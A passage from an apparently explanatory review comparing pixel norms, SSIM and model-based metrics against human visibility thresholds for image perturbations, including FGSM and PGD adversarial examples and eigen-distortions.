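| Small box | 288 | All values in a central box of 8 by 12 pixels |
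| Large box | 30,603 | All values in a central box of 101 by 101 pixels |
| Whole image | 268,203 | All values |
| FGSM | Nearly all | Attack on Inception v3 |
| PGD | Varies | Attack on Inception v3 towards a chosen wrong label |

Participants pressed the right arrow key to raise the strength by one and the left arrow key to lower it by one. They were not told what the pattern was or how strong it had become. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. In the hand-made directions, they could give up if they still saw no difference at a strength of 128. The two attack directions had no upper limit, but no one went beyond 80.

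A unit of strength is defined differently for the attacks. Sen and colleagues scaled both attack directions to an L2 length of 127.5. If FGSM spreads that length evenly over all 268,203 values, each key press adds about a quarter of a step to each value. Because the display rounds to whole steps, the picture would then change only about once every four presses.

Each participant completed 30 such trials (ten directions on three photographs) and four attention checks. In the checks, another photograph stayed unchanged up to a strength of 19 and turned very noisy at 20. Anyone who submitted a strength outside 18 to 22 in any of the four was excluded. Of the 68 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 42 passed.

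Participants gave up in 13.2% of all trials, but in 50.8% and 51.6% of trials in the two single-value directions. With 126 trials per direction, that is 64 and 65 trials, which leaves only 37 in the other eight directions combined. So about half the participants could not see a change to a single red value, even when it was half the full range.

### Patterns that should have matched

On the cat, the median participant noticed the red eyes at a strength of 37 and the red dots only at 62. Both patterns change 288 red values, so every pixel norm predicts equal thresholds. Sen and colleagues compared the two sets of responses with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect any kind of difference between two distributions and can include people who gave up. The p-value was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, far below their cutoff of about 0.001, which corrects for nine tests. Sen and colleagues suggest that people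 look at an animal's eyes and so notice changes there sooner.

Colour also affected the threshold. On the panda, the median threshold was 57.5 for the red dots and 31 for the full-colour dots (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴), though both patterns change 288 values at random places.

The prediction about larger patterns mostly held, since thresholds tended to fall as more values changed. But on the panda, people noticed the large box at a median of 6 and the whole-image change only at 9.5, although the whole-image change alters nearly nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues think the panda's black-and-white fur made the edge of the box stand out. The whole-image pattern has no such edge, and because it lightens dark areas and darkens light ones, it mostly looks like a loss of contrast at low strengths.

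Another comparison in their data supports the same conclusion, though they do not use it as a test. The median just-noticeable FGSM change on the panda had an L1 norm of 1,068,581. That averages 3.98 steps over the image's 268,203 values, so nearly every value had moved by 4. The whole-image pattern also moves every value equally, but it became visible only at 9.5 steps. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2.4 under any pixel norm with p above 0.

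Every pixel norm does at least this badly on the panda, and this figure is much smaller than the condition numbers in the 2020 paper. In the comparisons that rule out all the norms at once, the thresholds differ by factors of 1.7 to 2.4.

Individual norms do worse. On the macaw, the median L2 norm at threshold was 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the whole-image change. On the cat, the L-infinity norm at threshold was 12 for the large box and 35 for the small one. L0 fails because it ignores strength. If people judged by L0, a pattern would be visible at every strength or at none, but people began to notice the patterns as their strength rose.

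### Type I and type II errors

A distance that is not constant at the threshold of visibility leads to two kinds of error. Sen (2020), in *Learning with the Help of a Teacher*, defines them for a detector that flags an image as visibly altered when its distance from the original reaches a limit r. A type I error is flagging an image that looks unchanged to people, and a type II error is failing to flag one that looks different to them. Here r is the attacker's norm budget, so a type I error is an invisible change outside the budget and a type II error is a visible change inside it.

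Sen and colleagues give an example of each at the usual budget of 8 steps in L-infinity.

The small box on the cat became visible at a median strength of 35, but Inception v3 began to misclassify the cat as a lynx at a strength of 20. At strengths from 20 to 34, the altered picture fooled the classifier while the typical participant saw no change, and a defender who considered only changes of up to 8 steps would have ignored it. Sen and colleagues call type I errors like this dangerous because neither defenders nor human inspectors are looking for them.

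FGSM on the panda is the opposite case. The median participant noticed the change at 4 steps, half the budget of 8, so attacks of 4 to 8 steps count as invisible under the budget even though a typical viewer would notice them. Defending against these attacks wastes effort if someone really is inspecting the images.

The two examples come from different photographs, but giving the cat a larger budget than the panda would not solve the problem, because the panda's own thresholds vary widely by direction. For the panda, a budget of 8 is too large for FGSM (4) and the large box (6), too small for the full-colour dots (31) and red dots (57.5), and about right for the whole-image change (9.5). Lowering it to 4 would stop the visible attacks but exclude even more invisible changes.

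Switching to the L2 norm has the same drawback. An L2 budget just under 526, the panda's threshold for full-colour dots, would also exclude visible FGSM and large-box changes. But it would exclude about nine tenths of the range in which the whole-image change is invisible. A budget of 4,920 would cover that range but allow the large box at 28 steps, nearly five times its threshold.

### The published condition numbers

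For each photograph, Sen and colleagues divided the largest distance at threshold among the ten directions by the smallest. When a participant gave up on a trial, the researchers knew only that the threshold was above 128. In one analysis, they discarded those trials and took the median of the rest. In the other, they counted those thresholds as infinite and used the first quartile, the value that a quarter of participants fall below.

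The study tested several distances besides the pixel norms. The earth mover's distance, as used here, measures how far pixel values have to shift to turn one image's histogram into the other's. The SSIM distance is 1 − SSIM. The network distance compares the 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. Calculating the network distance with the L1 and L-infinity norms gave similar results.

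| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity | Earth mover's | 1 − SSIM | Network (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, median | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 | 68,457 | 27,913 | 512 |
| Macaw, median | 49,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 48,210 | 56,933 | 683 |
| Cat, median | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 | 42,919 | 11,786 | 381 |
| Panda, first quartile | 84,379 | 163 | 20.3 | 17.1 | 79,777 | 16,353 | 704 |
| Macaw, first quartile | 23,752 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 21.6 | 23,300 | 255,502 | 355 |
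| Cat, first quartile | 31,787 | 61.4 | 7.6 | 24.2 | 30,031 | 68,609 | 329 |

(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw's median under L1. This must be a misprint for about 49,559, because the L1 figure is 518 times the L2 figure in every other row.)

The closest of these numbers to 1 is 5.7, for L3 on the macaw, and even that would mean a nearly sixfold difference between directions.

The factor of 518 also identifies the directions that produced the extremes. If two hand-made patterns change s₁ and s₂ values, their L1 ratio is √(s₁/s₂) times their L2 ratio. Since 518 is the square root of 268,203, the number of values in the image, the L1 and L2 extremes must be the whole-image change and the change to a single value. The L3 figures fit the same pair.

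### The panda without single-value changes

The same formula gives the single-value threshold behind the panda's L2 figure. The whole-image change became visible at a strength of 9.5, so its L2 norm was 9.5 × 518, or about 4,920. Dividing that by the published ratio of 142.6 gives 34.5, the strength at which the median participant who did not give up reported seeing the change in a single red value.

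That threshold is probably too low, because about half the participants gave up in these directions, and discarding them leaves the half with the lowest thresholds. If half gave up on the panda too, the true median is at least about 129, and the ratio to the whole-image change is at most 38.

Some of the remaining responses may also have been guesses. One red value among 268,203 is hard to find, and participants expected every picture to change eventually. The experiment had no trials without a change. The attention checks would not have excluded someone who tended to guess at around 30, because the noise in those checks appeared at 20.

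The next table leaves out the single-value directions and gives norms for the panda recalculated from the medians in Sen and colleagues' text. The ratios in the last row are new calculations, not results from either paper.

| Direction on the panda | Median strength | L1 | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-colour dots | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| Red dots | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
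| Large box | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| FGSM | 4 (per value) | 1,068,581 | 2,065 | 258 | 4 |
| Whole image | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Largest ÷ smallest | | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |

The L2 ratio drops from 142.6 to about 9, and the L1 ratio drops from 73,853 to 285. These are lower bounds for the eight remaining directions, since the text gives no panda medians for the red eyes, the small box or PGD. The L-infinity ratio stays at about 14 because the single-value threshold of 34.5 lies between the smallest and largest thresholds, so it never affected the ratio.

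A ninefold difference is still a serious failure for L2. It is also a better measure of the risk from attacks than 142.6, because few attackers would try to fool a classifier by changing one red value. Single-value changes are a fair test of the broader claim that L2 treats all directions as people do, but this experiment could not measure their thresholds well.

### Squared distances

The table of condition numbers makes 1 − SSIM look hundreds of times worse than L2. Much of this gap comes from comparing a squared distance with an unsquared one.

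If D is a distance with a condition number of κ, then D² has a condition number of

max D² / min D² = (max D / min D)² = κ².

Squaring a distance D does not change which of two images is farther from the original, and with a suitable limit, D² flags exactly the same images as D. Taking the tenth root of L2 would lower its condition number on the panda to 1.6 without making it match people any better. A condition number of exactly 1 keeps its meaning under such changes, but other values are comparable only between distances that grow at the same rate as a perturbation gets stronger.

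Every pixel norm doubles when the strength doubles. 1 − SSIM roughly quadruples, at least for small changes. Otero, La Torre and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging*, show this for two images x and y with an average value of zero:

1 − SSIM(x, y) = ‖x − y‖² / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + C).

Here ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the squared L2 distance, and the denominator barely changes when y is close to x. Real photographs do not have zero mean, but *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) derives the more general approximation 1 − SSIM ≈ δᵀGδ, where G is a matrix that depends on the original image. This has the form of a squared distance under a local metric, so √(1 − SSIM) is the quantity to compare with L2 distance.

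Taking square roots of the published figures (a step that the 2020 paper does not take) gives the following.

| | √(1 − SSIM), median | L2, median | √(1 − SSIM), first quartile | L2, first quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 167 | 142.6 | 128 | 163 |
| Macaw | 239 | 95.7 | 505 | 45.9 |
| Cat | 109 | 89.7 | 262 | 61.4 |

SSIM still does worse than L2 in five of the six comparisons, but the two are close on the panda. The correction is only approximate for large local changes, because 1 − SSIM has an upper limit.

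Single-value changes probably inflate these figures as well. The experiment's version of SSIM compares 7-by-7-pixel windows and averages the scores. One pixel lies in at most 49 of the 85,849 windows in a 299-by-299-pixel image, so changing it has almost no effect on the average.

The earth mover's figures are close to those for L1 because the L1 norm divided by the number of values is an upper limit on the earth mover's distance. Moving each pixel's value directly to its new value turns one histogram into the other with exactly that average change, and the earth mover's distance is the smallest average change that can do so. This distance also ignores position, so it is zero between a photograph and a copy with its pixels shuffled.

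The network distance has a different weakness in this experiment, because Sen and colleagues computed it from activations in Inception v3, the network whose output FGSM and PGD were designed to change. By the time people noticed the attacks, those activations had moved a long way. On the macaw, the median distance at threshold was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for the red dots. This shows that a defender should not measure visibility with the network under attack, but it is not a fair test of network distances in general.

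### Why L3 came closest

Sen and colleagues also asked which distance was the best approximation, and for this they used the spread of thresholds. For each photograph, they pooled all the just-noticeable images, without the trials in which people gave up, and calculated the standard deviation of

D(x, x₀) / D(x₀, 0),

where 0 is a black image. The division puts the distances on a common scale. L3 had the smallest spread. Sen ranks L2 next, followed by the earth mover's distance, L1, 1 − SSIM, L-infinity and the network distances.

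The condition numbers do not fully agree with the standard deviations. By condition number, L3 does best on the macaw and the cat but L-infinity does best on the panda, in both versions. A condition number depends only on the two most extreme directions, while a standard deviation uses all the responses.

L3 does well because it is a compromise between measuring how strongly each value changes and counting how many values change. People needed stronger changes to notice the patterns with 288 values than to notice the large ones. L-infinity measures only strength, so it gives the sparse patterns too large a norm. L1 gives full weight to the number of changed values, so it gives the whole-image change an enormous norm. With L3, a pattern with a thousand times as many changed values has the same norm at a tenth of the strength.

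But the ranking depends on the method of scaling. Dividing by the size of the photograph leaves some differences of scale, because if most just-noticeable changes are tiny compared with the photograph under a given distance, their standard deviation under that distance also tends to be small. Dividing the standard deviation by the average distance at threshold avoids this. The next table gives new calculations that apply both methods to the panda's five medians above, treating the photograph as a uniform grey.

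| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, in equivalent whole-image steps | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 20.4 |
| Standard deviation ÷ average | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

A perturbation scores 5 equivalent whole-image steps if its norm equals that of changing every value in the image by five steps. On this scale, L3 ranks first, and the four pixel norms in Sen's ranking keep their order. With the second method, L4 moves slightly ahead of L3, and L-infinity moves ahead of L1. The data therefore favour an exponent of about 3 or 4, but aren't enough to choose between them.

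Experiments on how vision pools a signal over area give a similar exponent. If a norm is constant at threshold, then a·s^(1/p) is constant, and the strength needed falls as s^(−1/p) when the pattern grows. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* reports that early studies of how people detect gratings found exponents of 3 to 4 for the same kind of sum. On the cat, the two boxes differ mainly in area, and their thresholds of 35 and 12 imply

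p = ln(30,603/288) / ln(35/12) ≈ 4.4.

No exponent fits every size, though. *Spatial summation in the human fovea* explains that for small, uniform spots of light, intensity times area is constant at threshold, which corresponds to p = 1. For larger spots, sensitivity increases less with area. On the panda, the threshold was higher for the whole image than for the large box, which no value of p can reproduce. L3 is therefore a rough average over the sizes in this experiment, and another exponent might fit a different set of patterns better.

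### Screens, memory and the choice of directions

Participants used their own desktops, laptops and tablets, so the experiment didn't control the brightness of a step or the size of a pixel on the retina. This matters less than it would for absolute thresholds, because the analysis compares directions and each person saw all ten on the same kind of device. But it still affects some directions more than others, since moving back from the screen can hide a single pixel or fine noise while leaving the edge of a large box visible. The threshold ratios therefore apply to a mixture of unknown screens and viewing distances.

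Having to remember the original may also have affected some directions more than others. A box creates an edge that was not in the photograph, and a viewer can spot it without recalling the original in detail. The whole-image pattern reduces contrast gradually, so a participant who did not go back to the start had to judge the change from memory. This may have raised the whole-image threshold, which is the largest L2 value on the panda. If a side-by-side comparison lowered that threshold to 5 steps, the ratio of 9.4 would fall to about 4.9.

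Sen and colleagues shuffled the 34 trials once and gave every participant the same order, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the results for some directions slightly more than others.

The published condition numbers for L1, L2 and L3 could be too high or too low. Sen and colleagues say their condition numbers underestimate the true ones, because testing more directions could only widen the range of thresholds. That would be true if every threshold were exact, but the thresholds are uncertain medians, and taking the largest and smallest of ten tends to exaggerate the range. Discarding the people who gave up widened it further for these three norms.

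Three photographs and ten directions are also a small sample of the possible changes. The hand-made patterns are dots and boxes, with no smooth gratings, blurs or colour gradients. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) is a more controlled test of 34 image metrics against human thresholds for patterns of known spatial frequency. People were most sensitive at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, while some metrics were too sensitive to coarser distortions.

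Sen and colleagues chose their directions partly to make the statistical tests simple, and nothing suggests that these include the most or least visible changes to the panda image. Finding those would require a model of vision to propose directions, since no one could test 268,203 dimensions by hand.

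## Finding the most and least visible distortions of a photograph

An experimenter can use a model of vision to choose the directions most worth testing. For a given photograph, the model predicts which direction of change people will notice most easily and which least easily, and the experimenter then measures human thresholds for those two.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues did this with twelve models and six photographs in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), and called the two predicted directions eigen-distortions. In a preliminary run with one observer, the pairs of directions from the best model had visibility thresholds that differed about 380-fold in L2 length. Several newer methods also give each photograph its own local metric, but their inventors have checked them by eye or against ratings of image quality, not against visibility thresholds.

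### Images with equal pixel error

In the 2000s, Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik popularised a demonstration in which they distorted one photograph in several ways, such as brightening, blurring and heavy compression, and adjusted each distortion until the mean squared error was the same. All the copies are at the same L2 distance from the original, so they lie on a sphere around it, but some look almost untouched and others look ruined.

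Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, give examples from databases in which people rated distorted photographs. In KADID-10k, where scores run from 1 to 5 and higher is better, a brightened photograph scored 4.4 and a blurred copy with the same PSNR scored 1.2. In TID2013, where scores run from 0 to 9, a photograph with colour noise scored 4.47 and a JPEG-compressed copy with nearly the same PSNR scored 1.66.

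These distortions are large. The brightened and blurred copies have a PSNR of about 21.5 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 21 steps out of 255, whereas the PSNR of a perturbation within the 8/255 budget never falls below 30 dB. The scores measure how bad visible damage looks, and ranking distortions this way may give a different order from ranking them by how strong they must be before people notice them. Equal-error images therefore show that L2 is a poor measure of quality, but they don't show where the visibility threshold lies in any direction.

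### Maximum Differentiation

Blur, noise and compression are only a few of the possible distortions. In 2008, Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced Maximum Differentiation, which searches for distortions instead of taking them from a fixed list. It compares two distances, such as L2 and SSIM. A program starts from a distorted copy of a photograph and alters it in small steps, keeping the L2 distance from the original fixed while raising SSIM as far as possible. It then repeats the search, this time lowering SSIM as far as possible.

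People compare the two images. If one looks much worse than the other, their equal L2 distances don't match what people see. If they look equally bad, their different SSIM values don't match. The experimenter then swaps the roles of the two distances and runs the search again.

For small changes, this search has an exact solution when L2 is the fixed distance and the other is a local metric with matrix M. The task is to find the largest and smallest values of δᵀMδ among all perturbations of length r. At an extreme, the gradient of δᵀMδ, which is 2Mδ, must be parallel to the gradient of ‖δ‖², which is 2δ. So

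Mδ = λδ,

and the extremes are eigenvectors of M. The squared perceptual distance is λ_max·r² at one end and λ_min·r² at the other. Eigen-distortions are thus what Maximum Differentiation finds for small changes at a fixed L2 length.

### From a model's responses to a threshold

Berardino and colleagues treat a model of vision as a function f that turns an image x into a list of responses. They assume that random noise limits how well an observer can tell two images apart, so the observer works from

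r = f(x) + n,

where n is independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every response. Fisher information is a standard statistical measure of how well noisy data like r distinguish x from its close neighbours. (Researchers have also derived a colour metric from it.) With Gaussian noise, the log probability of the responses is

log p(r|x) = −½‖r − f(x)‖² + constant.

Its gradient with respect to the image is Jᵀ(r − f(x)), or Jᵀn, where J is the Jacobian of f. The Fisher information matrix is the average of this gradient times its own transpose:

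E[JᵀnnᵀJ] = Jᵀ E[nnᵀ] J = JᵀJ.

The last step works because the average of nnᵀ is the identity matrix. The result is the same local metric M = JᵀJ that Martinez-Garcia and colleagues obtained from the distance between responses.

For a direction u of length 1, the threshold of any observer who relies on these responses obeys

T(u) ≥ β√(uᵀM⁻¹u).

The constant β depends on the amount of noise and on the experimental procedure. If u is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, the right-hand side becomes β/√λ. Berardino and colleagues assume that human thresholds either reach this limit or exceed it by a constant factor. The unknown constants then cancel in a ratio:

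T(least noticeable) / T(most noticeable) = √(λ_max/λ_min).

For the two-pixel viewer with M = diag(100, 1), the predicted ratio is 10, as before.

Away from the eigenvectors, this limit differs from the ellipse rule, in which a change becomes visible when δᵀMδ reaches a fixed value. For an equal change to both pixels, with β = 1, the ellipse rule gives a threshold of 0.141 and this limit gives 0.711. The ellipse rule describes an observer who knows which pattern to look for, while this limit describes one who must also allow for unknown changes in every other direction. Berardino and colleagues tested only eigenvectors, where the two agree.

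### Computing the two directions

The matrix M for a photograph is usually too large to store, but a program can multiply it by an image v without writing it out, because Mv = Jᵀ(Jv). A method called power iteration needs only this multiplication. The program starts with white noise, multiplies it by M, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until the image stops changing.

This works because the starting noise is a sum of eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales each eigenvector in the sum by its eigenvalue. The one with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. With M = diag(100, 1), starting noise of (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) after one step and (10,000, 1) after two, ignoring rescaling. By then it changes almost only the first pixel, the one the viewer sees best.

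To find the least noticeable direction, the program runs the same procedure on M − λ_max·I. The subtraction turns the largest eigenvalue into 0 and makes the smallest the most negative, so it now has the greatest magnitude. In the example, the new matrix is diag(0, −99), and one step gives a direction that changes only the second pixel.

The search for the least noticeable direction can be slow when many eigenvalues are close to zero, because the subtraction then makes them all nearly equal. If several are exactly zero, there are many directions to which the model does not respond at all (to first order), and the starting noise determines which one the program finds.

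### Measuring the thresholds

The experiment used six photographs from the Kodak collection. Berardino and colleagues show the distortions on their project website, applied to pictures of a parrot, hats, bikes, houses, boats and a door.

On each trial, the observer saw the original photograph and a distorted version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for half a second between them. The observer then chose the one that looked more distorted. Each distortion took 120 trials, and a staircase procedure adjusted its strength between trials. The threshold was the strength at which the observer chose correctly 75% of the time. For a choice between two presentations, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, close to the standard of 1 that Zhang and colleagues used.

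This design avoids several weaknesses of the arrow-key experiment. Observers who only guess are right 50% of the time, so guessing can't be mistaken for seeing the distortion. The observers also used a calibrated display, on which each photograph was 18 degrees wide.

Berardino and colleagues summarise a model's performance with the number

D = average of ln[T(least noticeable) / T(most noticeable)],

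taken over photographs and observers. T is a human threshold, measured as an L2 length. If D is 0, people need the same strength for both patterns, and each increase of 1 in D multiplies the typical ratio by about 2.7.

L2 served as the baseline. Its model is f(x) = x, so M is the identity matrix and every direction should be equally visible. Any two directions can therefore serve as the most and least visible. The experimenters used samples of white noise, for which D should be close to 0.

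A higher D means the model is better at finding the distortions that people see most and least easily. A model that matched people exactly would find the pair of directions with the largest possible threshold ratio. The ratio that any model achieves on a photograph is therefore a lower bound on the condition number of L2 for that photograph.

D does not measure how accurately a model predicts the size of the ratio. If people have a ratio of 300, a model that finds the right two directions but predicts a ratio of 10 gets the same D as a model that finds them and predicts 300.

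### Layers of an object classifier

Berardino and colleagues used ten observers to test VGG16, a many-layered network that sorts photographs by the objects in them. They used the network up to each of six depths as the model f. The shallowest depth was just before the first pooling step, which shrinks the network's image, and the deepest was the output of the last pooling step.

The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the late ones, and the first and third of the six predicted it best. As the layers got deeper, people found the "most noticeable" distortions easier to detect, which counts in favour of the deep layers. But people generally found the "least noticeable" distortions easier to detect too, so the deep layers were failing to respond to changes that people could see.

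One possible reason is that training made the network insensitive to those changes because they don't affect what an object is. Another is that the last of the six layers has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so JᵀJ must have eigenvalues of zero. The predicted threshold β/√λ is then infinite in some directions, even if people can see changes there.

The most noticeable eigen-distortion of a layer is the small change of a given L2 length that changes the layer's responses most. It is therefore close to what an attacker would choose to disrupt that layer under an L2 limit. The web page *Individual Layers of VGG16* shows these patterns for one photograph, both alone and added to the picture at the same amplitude, so readers can compare their visibility.

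### Similar ratings, different thresholds

In another experiment, with 19 observers, Berardino and colleagues compared models they had trained to predict human ratings of distorted images in the TID2008 database.

Their preferred model, On-Off, imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. It filters the image through two channels of opposite sign, divides each output by the local brightness and then by the local contrast, and suppresses negative values. The divisions, known as gain control, make a faint pattern change the responses less on a bright or busy background, which produces brightness adaptation and masking. Three simpler versions each lack some of these parts.

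The competitors were an ordinary four-layer convolutional network (CNN) and VGG-IQA, a weighted combination of the convolutional layers of VGG16.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with held-out ratings | Result with eigen-distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-Off | 12 | 0.82 | Best |
| LGG: one channel, both kinds of gain control | Fewer than 12 | 0.83 | Better than every VGG16 layer |
| LG: one channel, brightness gain control only | Fewer than 12 | 0.74 | Better than every VGG16 layer |
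| LN: one channel, no gain control | Fewer than 12 | 0.66 | Worse than LG |
| CNN | 436,908 | 0.86 | Slightly worse than early VGG16 layers |
| VGG-IQA | 13 | 0.84 | Slightly worse than early VGG16 layers |

The CNN, VGG-IQA and On-Off have similar correlations with ratings, from 0.82 to 0.86, with the CNN slightly ahead. But On-Off did much better than the other two when people looked at the eigen-distortions. LG also beat the CNN on that test, despite a correlation of only 0.74.

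Ratings can miss such failures because a database contains only the kinds of distortion its makers thought of. A model with hundreds of thousands of parameters can fit the ratings of those distortions and still respond wrongly in the many directions the database doesn't cover. Eigen-distortions test the model in the directions where it predicts that changes are most and least visible. Berardino and colleagues argue that the fixed structure of On-Off, which leaves only 12 parameters to fit, prevents most of these errors.

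The 2017 paper plots D in a chart. *Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models*, a conference abstract by Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017), gives preliminary figures for one observer and the same number of photographs. It uses logarithms to base 2, so the threshold ratio is 2 to the power D. The last column below gives these ratios, calculated from the abstract's figures.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | D (base 2) | Threshold ratio |
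|---|---|---|---|
| On-Off | 0.83 | 8.57 | 380 |
| CNN with batch normalization | 0.86 | 3.68 | 13 |
| CNN with local response normalization | 0.86 | 2.19 | 4.6 |

The two CNNs have the same correlation with ratings, but their threshold ratios differ by a factor of nearly 3. Local response normalization is a form of gain control that divides each response by the strength of its neighbours, yet the network that used it did worst. So gain control alone does not seem to explain On-Off's success. Where it acts and how freely the rest of the model can vary probably matter too.

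The ratio of 380, a geometric mean over six photographs, is the strongest evidence so far against L2. The true L2 condition number must be at least that high for one or more of the photographs. For the panda in the arrow-key experiment, it was only about 9 without the single-value changes. An L2 budget small enough to hide the most visible pattern would exclude changes hundreds of times as long that this observer could not see.

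But this figure comes from one person, and the abstract gives no margin of error. It also applies only to L2. The L-infinity ratio for the same patterns could be higher or lower, depending on how each pattern spreads its change over the pixels.

An attacker may not be able to exploit the whole 380-fold range either, because the least noticeable pattern helps only if it also changes the classifier's answer. Berardino and colleagues did not test whether it does.

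### What the extremes leave out

We can infer little about the middle axes of an ellipsoid from its longest and shortest ones. For example, two models of a three-pixel image, A and B, could have local metrics diag(100, 50, 1) and diag(100, 2, 1). Both predict that people are most sensitive to changes in the first pixel, with a threshold of 0.1, and least sensitive to changes in the third, with a threshold of 1. They have the same eigen-distortions, so any experiment on those two directions gives them the same D. But for the second pixel, model A predicts a threshold of 0.141 and model B predicts 0.707.

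This difference matters for a norm budget. The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its axis lengths, so the region of invisible changes is five times as large under B as under A. For a 299-by-299 colour photograph, the ellipsoid has 268,203 axes, and eigen-distortions test only two of them. They can show that changes of the same L2 size differ greatly in visibility, but not how many directions have low or high thresholds.

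White noise provides a little more information, because the average of uᵀMu over random directions u of length 1 is the average of all the eigenvalues. Under the ellipse rule, a threshold for white noise therefore gives a rough estimate of that average, provided that a few eigenvalues don't dominate. A few large eigenvalues can still raise the average when many others are small.

Another problem is that the prediction is least reliable for the least noticeable pattern, which sets the top of the range. A local metric comes from the model's derivatives at the original photograph, so it is accurate only for small changes. People notice this pattern only when it is strong, and by then the derivatives may be quite different.

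Zhou and colleagues (2023) addressed the blind spot between the extremes by looking for directions where two models disagree. They maximise and minimise the ratio

uᵀM_A u / uᵀM_B u,

which turns Maximum Differentiation into a comparison of two local metrics. In the example, the ratio is 50/2 = 25 for the middle pixel and 1 for either of the others, so the search goes straight to the pixel that eigen-distortions miss. Its square root, 5, is the factor between the two predicted thresholds.

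### Principal distortions

*Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extends this comparison to any number of models. Let d(u) = √(uᵀMu) be a model's sensitivity to a direction u. Feather and colleagues choose the pair of directions u and v for which the log sensitivity ratio, ln[d(u)/d(v)], varies most across the models. They call the pair principal distortions, by analogy with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

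For models A and B above, if u is the middle pixel and v is the first pixel, the log ratio is −0.35 for A and −1.96 for B. The difference of 1.61 is ln 5, which corresponds to the same fivefold disagreement.

Testing N models with eigen-distortions requires measuring 2N thresholds per photograph, while principal distortions require only two, however many models there are. An experimenter can then discard the models that fit the human thresholds badly, compute a new pair of distortions for the rest, and repeat. If each round removes half the models, the total is about 2·log₂N thresholds.

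Feather and colleagues applied the method to On-Off and its three simpler versions, but judged the results by eye instead of measuring those thresholds. For each model, they scaled the two distortions so that the model was equally sensitive to both. Both distortions were visible for On-Off and for LN, the version without gain control. For LG and LGG, one was obvious and the other invisible.

Feather and colleagues say that this agrees with the earlier experiment because On-Off again does well. But the order of the simpler models is different. LN was the weakest of the four with eigen-distortions and is now one of the two best, while LG and LGG have dropped to the bottom. Judging by eye is imprecise, since two visible patterns may not be equally visible. Still, a real reversal would not be surprising, because a model can fit human vision well along one pair of axes and badly along another.

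The method also showed a difference between two object classifiers across 100 photographs. AlexNet, an older network, was relatively more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas. People are also more sensitive in smooth areas, because texture masks changes, so ResNet50 may be closer to human vision in this respect, though the comparison did not test human viewers.

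Adversarial training made a bigger difference than the choice of network. In a set of ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet50, the principal distortions separated the networks by training. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to a pattern that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. Training on images with altered textures had no comparable effect.

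### A metric learned from photographs alone

On-Off needed human ratings to set its 12 parameters. *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Information-Estimation Metric (IEM), a local metric derived from unlabelled photographs using a neural network that removes noise from images.

The IEM is based on a link between noise removal and probability. When the best possible denoiser cleans an image with added Gaussian noise, its correction is proportional to the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image, so it points towards more probable images. To compare two photographs, the IEM adds the same noise to both and averages the squared difference between their gradients over many noise samples. It then adds up these averages over a range of noise levels and takes the square root of the total as the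 distance.

For a small change to an image x, the IEM has the local metric

G(x) = ∫₀^Γ E[(I − γC)²] dγ.

Here γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, C is the covariance matrix of the denoiser's remaining uncertainty about the clean image, and Γ is the highest ratio included. The metric is sensitive to changes where the denoiser removes nearly all the noise (γC close to 0) and insensitive where it can't tell noise from detail (γC close to I). Noise is easier to remove from a clear sky than from foliage, so the metric is more sensitive to changes in the sky. This is a form of masking, and it emerges without any data on human vision.

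A one-dimensional case shows how direction comes in. Suppose that images vary along one direction with a Gaussian distribution of variance s². The remaining uncertainty is s²/(1 + γs²), so I − γC becomes 1/(1 + γs²), and the integral is

G = Γ/(1 + Γs²).

As Γ grows, G approaches 1/s², so the metric is most sensitive to changes in directions along which photographs rarely vary. For photographs, Ohayon and colleagues set Γ to 1/4, which gives G = 1/(4 + s²) and keeps the sensitivity bounded.

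The Gaussian case also suggests that the metric gives too much weight to very fine patterns. Photographs vary less at fine scales than at coarse ones, so the Gaussian formula gives a fine pattern at least as much weight as a coarse one of the same L2 length, but people cannot see a pattern that is fine enough. Real photographs are not Gaussian, and the learned metric may behave differently. Measuring people's detection thresholds at several spatial frequencies would be a good test.

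Ohayon and colleagues test the IEM on existing databases of ratings and of choices between images. On three standard rating databases, it does about as well as distances trained on human judgements. It does poorly on a database of texture similarity, although a variant that, like the IEM, needs no human labels does much better there. They also draw ellipses of "discrimination thresholds", which they compute by applying the formula for G to simple two-dimensional distributions rather than by testing observers.

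### The Jacobian lens distance

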